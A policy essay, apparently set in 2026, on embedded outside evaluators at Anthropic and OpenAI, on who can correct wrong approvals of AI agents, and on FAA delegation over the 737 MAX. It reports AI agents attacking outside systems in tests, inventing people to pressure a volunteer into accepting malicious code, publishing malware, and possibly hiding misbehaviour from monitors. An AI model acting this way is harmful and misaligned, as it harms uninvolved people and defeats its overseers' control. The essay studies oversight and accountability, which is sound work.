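METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. This is a strong protection because METR can tell readers when it thinks Anthropic has hidden something important.

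In return, METR accepted binding confidentiality rules. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The rules protect Anthropic's secrets, but they also prevent the team's six members from asking most of their METR colleagues for a second opinion on confidential evidence.

These terms seem to have come out of bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The Reuters story, as run by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had a strong bargaining position at the time because Amodei had already publicly promised embedded evaluators and few other organisations could do the job.

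Evaluators in the lower tiers have less freedom. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is currently in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. If the new review never appears, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic blocked it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, under the same rules on cuts as METR.

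Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate models, attack them in tests and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. An embarrassing finding by Faculty could endanger this partnership, which is worth far more to Accenture than any evaluation fee. Faculty may also end up judging safeguards that its parent company helped to build.

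Anthropic says that outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence, which includes having no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR comes close to meeting all of these criteria. It is hard to see how Faculty meets the independence criterion unless Accenture keeps the evaluation work well apart from the joint investment.

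Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A regulator sends those examiners, and the bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotate them. Six people with an employee's access, he says, also get an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. He would still rather have the scheme than not. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called it the best news he had seen all week.

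### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements cover models during training and internal use, which testing before release mostly misses. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the job.

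Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another. Finding no attempts during internal use is reassuring only if monitors could have detected one, and passing the tests is stronger evidence if nothing in training taught the model to misbehave.

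OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

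Suppose OpenAI used a repair agent in-house, and an engineer told Apollo over lunch that the agent had deleted customer records and nobody had followed up. If the engineer was not on the approved list, Apollo would have to go to OpenAI before discussing it properly, and OpenAI might then learn who wanted to talk. If the engineer was on the list, Apollo could publish the account only after finding the deletion in the logs or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

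Attestation has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and published rumours can do unfair damage. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. But employees with bad news about OpenAI would take a risk by talking to Apollo, and Apollo could probably learn the most from them.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold material from the start for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. The intellectual property ground is broad, since it covers most of what a frontier developer knows about training.

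METR begins by examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It may set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and OpenAI's monitoring logs. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the monitoring itself later.

ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after the main training. It will have access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will use its own software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information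 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the arrangements. Press reports and published extracts do not mention who may end them early. The last column assumes that the developer can withdraw access unless a contract prevents it, because both schemes are voluntary and the evaluators depend on the companies' systems.

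| Evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations and grants | Anthropic, but METR has roughly staff-level access | Nobody, though Anthropic can require narrow cuts | Presumably Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported, but Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to safeguards | Anthropic | Not reported | Presumably Anthropic |
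| METR at OpenAI | METR, from donations and grants | OpenAI, but METR sets priorities within one training run | Not reported | Presumably OpenAI |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI, including the choice of interviewees | OpenAI can require cuts and decline to confirm employees' statements | Presumably OpenAI; due to last four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers | Not reported | Presumably OpenAI |
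| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported | Presumably OpenAI |

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack. She also questioned how access could be employee-like if assessors can discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list.

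Evaluators benefit from access to a company's Slack because staff are likely to mention problems to one another there before anyone writes a report. When OpenAI paused its long-running model in July, the useful evidence was about what the model had done in everyday use. An assessor who sees only the documents OpenAI selects will learn of that kind of problem late or not at all.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to check its account, but Apollo's own announcement and OpenAI's published terms support the main points.

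OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they have a way to get a statement from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

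The lack of standards explains some of the caution, but not the gap with Anthropic, which had no standards to follow a month earlier and still gave METR's team something close to an employee's access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible partners to do valuable work when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the company has walked back Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged, and did not mention his pledge. But it called them a first phase, so later agreements could still honour the pledge.

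OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have already improved once. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside the company. Escorts accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could cut sensitive details, and the researchers could not disclose the cuts, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the improved terms, Apollo will be able to explain how cuts affect its conclusions.

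Even on short visits in 2026, researchers found previously unknown weaknesses in how each company monitors its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

### What remains after refusing fees

METR says it accepts no payment for assessing risk. Its money comes from private donors, charitable foundations and public bodies. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what CAISI receives in a year. METR would lose no income if a developer stopped dealing with it.

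Losing AI developers' support could prevent METR from doing much of its work. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Running an agent for days uses many tokens, so a developer that limits them also limits how long an evaluator can test.

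METR relies heavily on developers' cooperation for its risk assessments. It lists 22 assessments on its website, going back to March 2023, and labels 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download. METR cannot assess a closed American model as thoroughly without the developer's help.

An evaluator in this position has some reason to accept a narrow question, agree to a cut or soften a sentence to be invited back. There is no public evidence that METR has done any of these things. Developers also depend on METR to some degree, because dismissing a respected non-profit soon after a critical report would look like an admission. That restraint works only if the public notices, so it would be much weaker if a company offered less access the next time and called it a change of scope.

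METR has wanted firmer commitments for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that its early tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others were informal pilots, and that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments. Anthropic's scheme gives METR something of that kind, but the commitment comes from Anthropic, and no law gives METR a right to stay.

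Access has still become more substantial. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see how much of the argument depended on evidence they had to take on trust.

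### What METR asked for

In October METR proposed that developers let outside assessors interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers disclose any limits on access and any redactions. It said that assessors studying how an unreleased model behaves should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. The aim was to find the worst things that a developer's agents could plausibly do.

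OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's November assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. Under the proposal, an employee could have told METR privately about the deleted customer records. Apollo's terms, which OpenAI agreed to a month later, require OpenAI to approve the employee or be told about the conversation beforehand.

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how limited time and staff can weaken an evaluation. Two METR staff and one researcher from another non-profit carried it out. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the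 three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

METR had too few days inside the company and too few people to use them. Money probably didn't limit this investigation, given how much METR had raised. An approver would face the same shortage more often. Checking the repair agent each time before giving it more freedom could take several people weeks, and a frontier developer may have many agents. If evaluators rely on other AI systems to read the logs, they also need to know whether those systems would notice a deletion that the repair agent had tried to hide. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour.

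### Friends, former colleagues and funders

METR refuses money from AI developers, but some of its people have close personal and professional ties to those companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of AI safety over the summer and has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too closely tied to the top companies.

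A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation his spouse worked on had ended. That leaves open whether he and OpenAI had discussed the appointment by then, and METR is likely to assess OpenAI again. An investigator whose spouse helps govern a company should not take part in assessing it. Recusal would take one person off one METR project and remove an obvious reason to doubt the findings.

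Curi also reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity. An evaluator too friendly with OpenAI would be inclined to overlook faults and approve unsafe agents, while one convinced that AI threatens everyone might see danger in a safe agent and refuse it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Publishing methods and evidence would let outsiders look for both, but confidentiality limits how much METR can publish.

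Government institutes also have ties to private evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR and works with it as a partner. METR belongs to the consortium that NIST set up around the institute that became CAISI, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. These links help the institutes learn from people who have seen inside several companies, but they weaken the case for having a public institute repeat some of a private evaluator's tests. If UK AISI checked METR's work, it would be checking an organisation it had funded, and a serious error would reflect badly on both.

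AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The nature of the work supports their argument, since evaluators have to recognise, for example, when a model is pretending to be aligned because it has detected a test, and few people outside this community have much experience of that. CAISI lost someone with experience inside a frontier developer when the Trump administration removed Collin Burns.

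Other possible evaluators also have business ties. Accenture has a billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic, and Booz Allen sells technology services to the government. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise and few personal ties to each other, but they would also see their rivals' most valuable secrets. Curi reports that some people consider the idea unlikely because competition is so fierce.

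Keeping the experts and managing their conflicts of interest would be more practical. Evaluators could publish their staff's relevant marriages, past employers and shareholdings, and have staff wait a year or two before assessing a former employer. The waiting period would rule out many qualified people, because so many of them come from a handful of companies. Illinois and California have written rules against financial conflicts, but those rules would not clearly cover an old friendship or a shared belief about AI. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics think private evaluators will always have such conflicts, as accountants have had, and that only state regulation can solve the problem. But state regulators would hire from the same small group.

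### No power to withhold approval

An embedded evaluator is well placed to notice a company giving an agent more freedom. If Anthropic decided to let an agent repair its live service for four days without an engineer, METR's team might hear of the plan from colleagues, read the test results and object before the agent started. Anthropic might well listen, since METR could later publish its objection, but it could also ignore the objection and go ahead immediately.

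The evaluators take months to report. METR's reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, and Apollo's work at OpenAI is due to last four months. An agent that starts unsupervised work today could do a great deal of damage before either evaluator's report came out. The evaluators in the two schemes cannot block an agent's autonomy, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to wait for their approval.

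## Who can correct a wrong approval?

An embedded evaluator can object when a company trusts an agent too much, but cannot undo the decision. An approver's decision would have more force, but would sometimes be wrong. Someone would then have to find the mistake, reverse it and make the approver more careful next time. Citizens have more ways to do this with a public institute than with an audit firm, which is a good reason to prefer an institute. But those ways are slow, and some work only on a body with legal powers. In 2026 they also worked much better against a government that blocked a product than against one that silenced its own testers.

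### The argument for public authority

People can accept risks for themselves, so the company in the example can let a repair agent act freely on its own files. Accepting a risk on behalf of strangers is harder to justify, and medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

Some AI agents can harm people who never chose to deal with them. Nobody can ask all of those people for permission, so a body that answers to them has to decide for them. A government answers to its citizens through elections and courts, while an audit firm answers to its owners and clients. On this argument, a firm may advise on whether to approve an agent but has no right to decide.

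American constitutional law contains a similar idea. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected that Congress had given private people power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

The strength of the argument depends on who could get hurt. If the repair agent can damage only one company's service, the people at risk are mainly its customers, who agreed to its terms and can leave. Most of them won't know about the agent, so their consent means little, but the case is close to ordinary product safety. The argument is much stronger for the agents that misbehaved in tests in 2026, because they targeted companies and programmers with no connection to the tests.

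Governments also routinely let private firms make decisions like this. When a New York garage passes a dirty car, everyone on the street is exposed to the exhaust, yet few people dispute the garage's right to issue certificates. But the garage's authority comes from state law, and the state can take it away. So the argument requires a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable and to be able to take the job away from whoever does it badly. Private firms could still run the tests and even sign the approval.

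Holding public office does not by itself make an approver easy to correct either. Howard Lutnick was a member of the cabinet when he cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, and by Anthropic's account he gave no details of the concern. If citizens cannot find out why an official acted, correcting him is not much easier for them than correcting a private firm. The argument still counts heavily against the present arrangement, in which the developer accepts the risk on everyone's behalf.

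### Correcting a public institute

Elections are the least precise way to correct a wrong approval. Voters can remove a government whose institute approved a dangerous agent, but they vote only every few years and on many issues at once.

Between elections, British ministers must answer to Parliament for their departments, one of which includes UK AISI, but answering can be a formality. In September, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked the prime minister about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes the prime minister as replying that AI posed risks to national security and could also help with them, which did not settle whether the report was true. In the United States, cabinet secretaries answer to the president, though congressional committees can question them and demand documents.

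Courts currently have little to overturn, because the test results of UK AISI and CAISI bind nobody. Court review would matter more if an institute gained formal authority. British judges can overturn a public body's decision if it was unlawful, unfair or irrational, and American judges have similar powers over federal agencies. Judges do not usually redo the technical judgment. A court could tell an approver to reconsider because the approver had ignored evidence that the repair agent deleted records, but the court would not decide for itself whether the agent was safe.

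Lutnick's order was binding. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over it in federal court. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to find narrower grounds, such as the constitution. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls before the end of the month, which probably left the court little to decide. Formal authority therefore brings court review only if the legislature that grants the authority does not also exempt it from review.

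In principle, anyone, including foreigners, can already request documents from both institutes under freedom-of-information law. But both countries exempt material whose release would harm national security and much of what companies supply in confidence, and a test report on a frontier model contains plenty of both. The Protect Democracy Project's difficulty in getting documents on the voluntary testing framework shows how long a determined office can withhold them.

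### Correcting a private auditor

A contract lets a client dismiss its auditor, but a client that wanted approval has little reason to do so when the approval is wrong. The people the agent could harm are not parties to the contract, and the auditor's reputation protects them only if the mistake becomes known.

An accreditation body can withdraw its recognition from a firm that breaks the rules. This hurts a firm whose customers insist on accreditation, but AI evaluators can generally work without it. From 2029, California will be able to remove auditors from its registry. Injured people can also sue the company and sometimes the auditor, though usually long after the harm. The cases against social media companies over harm to children began in 2022. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, denying the allegations but agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and to let an independent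 auditor check its compliance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawsuits can therefore change a company's behaviour a great deal, but an AI agent could do years of damage first.

| Means | UK AISI | CAISI | Commercial auditor | What formal authority would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Yes, through the government | Yes, through the president and Congress | No | Voters could hold a government to specific approvals |
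| Ministerial responsibility | Yes, ministers answer in Parliament | Weaker, since secretaries answer to the president | No | A minister would have a decision to defend, not just advice |
| Legislative inquiry | Yes | Yes | A committee can question the firm but not overrule it | A law could require regular reports to legislators |
| Court review | Little to review | Little to review | Generally none | Courts could overturn unlawful approvals and refusals |
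| Freedom of information | Yes, with wide exemptions | Yes, with wide exemptions | No | Decisions and reasons would be on file to request |
| Contract | Developers can stop cooperating | Developers can stop cooperating | Yes, but only for the client | Developers could no longer walk away |
| Loss of accreditation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Only if the firm holds one | The state could strike off a firm that it had licensed |
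| Lawsuits for damages | Possible but hard | Possible but hard | Possible but slow | An approval would be easier to connect to the harm |

### Congress and CAISI

CAISI stopped publishing in June. Congress did not start asking why until August, and the Associated Press was still reporting the halt in November.

Congress moved faster over the block on Anthropic's models. Members of both parties were demanding to know its legal basis before the end of June, and Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had to defend it to a House committee in July. A company that is refused can object immediately and usually has lawyers, but an unsafe approval may have no victims to complain until the damage starts. An approver that expects complaints mostly from the companies it refuses therefore has a reason to favour approval.

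New laws have been slow too. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising its funding to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). CAISI still had no founding statute in November.

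Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how a good reason for urgency can fade. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee amend and vote on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By 1 December, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

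Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Senator Ed Markey joked about the number of subpoenas to come. The new majorities take over in January 2027, about seven months after CAISI stopped publishing, which is long enough for a repair agent to finish about 50 four-day stretches of work.

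Subpoenas can take much longer to work. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021.

CAISI will also have to compete for attention. Lau and colleagues list promised investigations into AI companies, data centres, surveillance, ties between the White House and the industry, and Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and returned in November amid a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single select panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess AI failures quickly. This is encouraging, but caucuses cannot issue subpoenas.

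The election changed which party can demand documents about CAISI, though the Trump administration will control the agency until January 2029. Republican legislators could have pressed the same questions harder in August, but they had less to gain from the answers.

### UK AISI's runaway test

Two testing failures in 2026 give some idea of how each kind of approver would behave after its own mistake. In both, the tester's agents acted against outsiders without permission, though neither failure involved an approval.

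Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a UK AISI cyber test targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance.

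The institute's own security team noticed data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute published an account of the incident on 4 August. By then it had told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, and worked with it to notify the users involved. In the account, the institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

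UK AISI investigated itself, with help from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also planned an independent review by METR, which it helps fund. In October, AISI published two follow-ups that it wrote itself, one on its security changes and one on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered publicly for the incident that week. "The actions failed. AISI caught it and stopped it quickly," he told The Indian Express. His claim of speed was generous, since the behaviour had begun three days before anyone noticed. Ministerial responsibility led him to defend the institute, which is unsurprising, because a minister who presents an institute as world-leading has little reason to dwell on its failures.

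Apart from the pause in testing and the security changes, there is no public sign that the institute faced consequences, such as a dismissal or a parliamentary inquiry. Its standing has since risen. On 30 November the prime minister read aloud from its letter of advice to a committee of MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, and announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI.

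### Irregular's open test environment

Irregular is an Israeli company with about 35 employees that tests models for developers before release. In spring 2026 it mistakenly left test machines connected to the internet, though the models had been told they were offline. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then broke into outside systems. Anthropic's models reached three organisations, and one of these models published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

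The clients found and announced the problem. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its test runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), and then alerted Irregular. Anthropic went public at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google confirmed its case only in mid-September.

On 7 August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. In September, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches came from the same fault and that it had told the developers concerned in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). So Irregular apparently already knew about Google when it declined to answer.

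Besides causing embarrassment, the late disclosures meant that for weeks the public heard about several models at several companies getting out of control, when much of the problem was one supplier's mistake. A regulator that responded by tightening rules only on the models would have left that mistake in place.

Irregular also investigated itself, while each client looked into its own incident. The firm said it had fixed the fault and would publish a paper on running such tests safely. In August its chief executive, Dan Lahav, published an 11,000-word post that did not explain what had gone wrong. In November he blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If the time pressure came from clients rushing to release their models, depending on clients can make a tester careless as well as lenient.

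The commercial penalties seem to have been light. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular, although Anthropic had paused the affected tests. They may have been right to stay, because Irregular is one of the few firms that know how to test hacking skills. But this left Irregular largely unpunished through its contracts, the most available means of punishing a private tester. Martin got no answer from Irregular or its clients about whether the victims planned to sue or whether the police had been in touch.

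UK AISI comes out better in the comparison because it told the public within a week what its agents had done and why it was partly to blame. One case on each side is too little evidence to credit this to its being a public body. No known law required the institute to publish, and CAISI, which is also a public body, had fallen silent. Private firms can be open too, as Anthropic was about its own models. The tests run by both kinds of body also needed an outsider with the power to demand answers, and UK AISI, the obvious candidate to examine Irregular, had already published research with it.

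### People who cannot vote for the approver

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and reached private data. Narayan described the case in a speech reported in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, and said the Australian government knew of no medical records being accessed. Australians had no say in how much freedom OpenAI gave the agent, and they would also have had no say if an American institute had approved it.

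The argument for public authority is harder to make when a risk crosses borders. An American institute has a better claim than an audit firm to accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but not on behalf of Australians. Taken strictly, the argument requires a joint body that answers to everyone at risk, and no such body has power over AI. Under a more modest version, each government would protect its own people and keep the right to refuse what another has approved.

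Governments need access to the models to exercise that right. In September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Narayan lobbied the White House and got UK AISI's access back. Britain probably has the best-funded institute of its kind, yet for a time its ability to check American models depended on a foreign president, and smaller countries have less to bargain with.

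Foreign recognition, where one country accepts another's approval, would spare developers repeated tests and give some protection to countries without an institute. But a wrong approval would take effect in every country that recognised it, and people there would have less influence over whoever made the mistake.

Britain's approach to medicines avoids some of this. Since January 2024, its medicines regulator has been able to rely on assessments by trusted foreign regulators, including the American one, but it still makes the final decision and can refuse. Companies get a quicker answer, and patients can still hold a British regulator and British ministers responsible.

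UK AISI's international agreements have so far been about sharing knowledge. In 2026 it agreed to exchange research with Australia's institute and assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI. ITPro reports that Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and plans to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027. Governments have no approvals to recognise yet, so they could start by sharing the evidence that approvals would be based on. A foreign government that receives full test results can disagree with the tester instead of having to trust a certificate.

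Recognition also covers only the agents that a country lets into its market. An agent approved for work on American servers would need no Australian permission but could still reach Australian websites. The people running those websites would probably find a prompt warning more useful than a recognised certificate. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. An approver could make notifying victims and their governments of such activity a condition of every approval.

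## How have public and private approvers performed in other industries?

Regulators of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have the kind of power that an approver of AI agents would need. Both public and private approvers have made serious mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees check much of the 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed less than five months apart. A private German certifier kept passing a French company's breast implants while the company filled them with industrial silicone. Purely public bodies have also failed, especially when they promoted an industry or collected money from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once took so long to review drugs that patients protested outside its headquarters. Few studies compare public and private approvers doing the same job. The best one, on medical devices, favours the public system,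 but the two systems also applied different standards.

### Boeing employees as the FAA's inspectors

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees check some parts on its behalf. It used to choose and supervise these people individually. Under the present system, called organization designation authorization, the FAA authorises a company, which then assigns its own representatives to act for the FAA, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. The representatives signed on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

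The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. Some FAA engineers therefore assessed a milder system than the one Boeing installed. Similarly, if a company tested its repair agent with read-only access and later gave it the database password, the tests would cover a less powerful agent than the one in use.

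The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both, false sensor readings caused the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the committee identified, including pressure to keep production on schedule, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalty of the Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more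 than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it.

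Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the central charge of concealment has independent support, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA itself also made bad decisions. The committee called its oversight "grossly insufficient" and said that, after Boeing objected, FAA managers overruled their own engineers, who had wanted better protection for the rudder cables. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash followed about three months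 later. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators also grounded it before the FAA did.

This is strong evidence of how delegated approval can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Manufacturers' employees had checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf for decades while flying became much safer, and no comparable airliner was certified without them.

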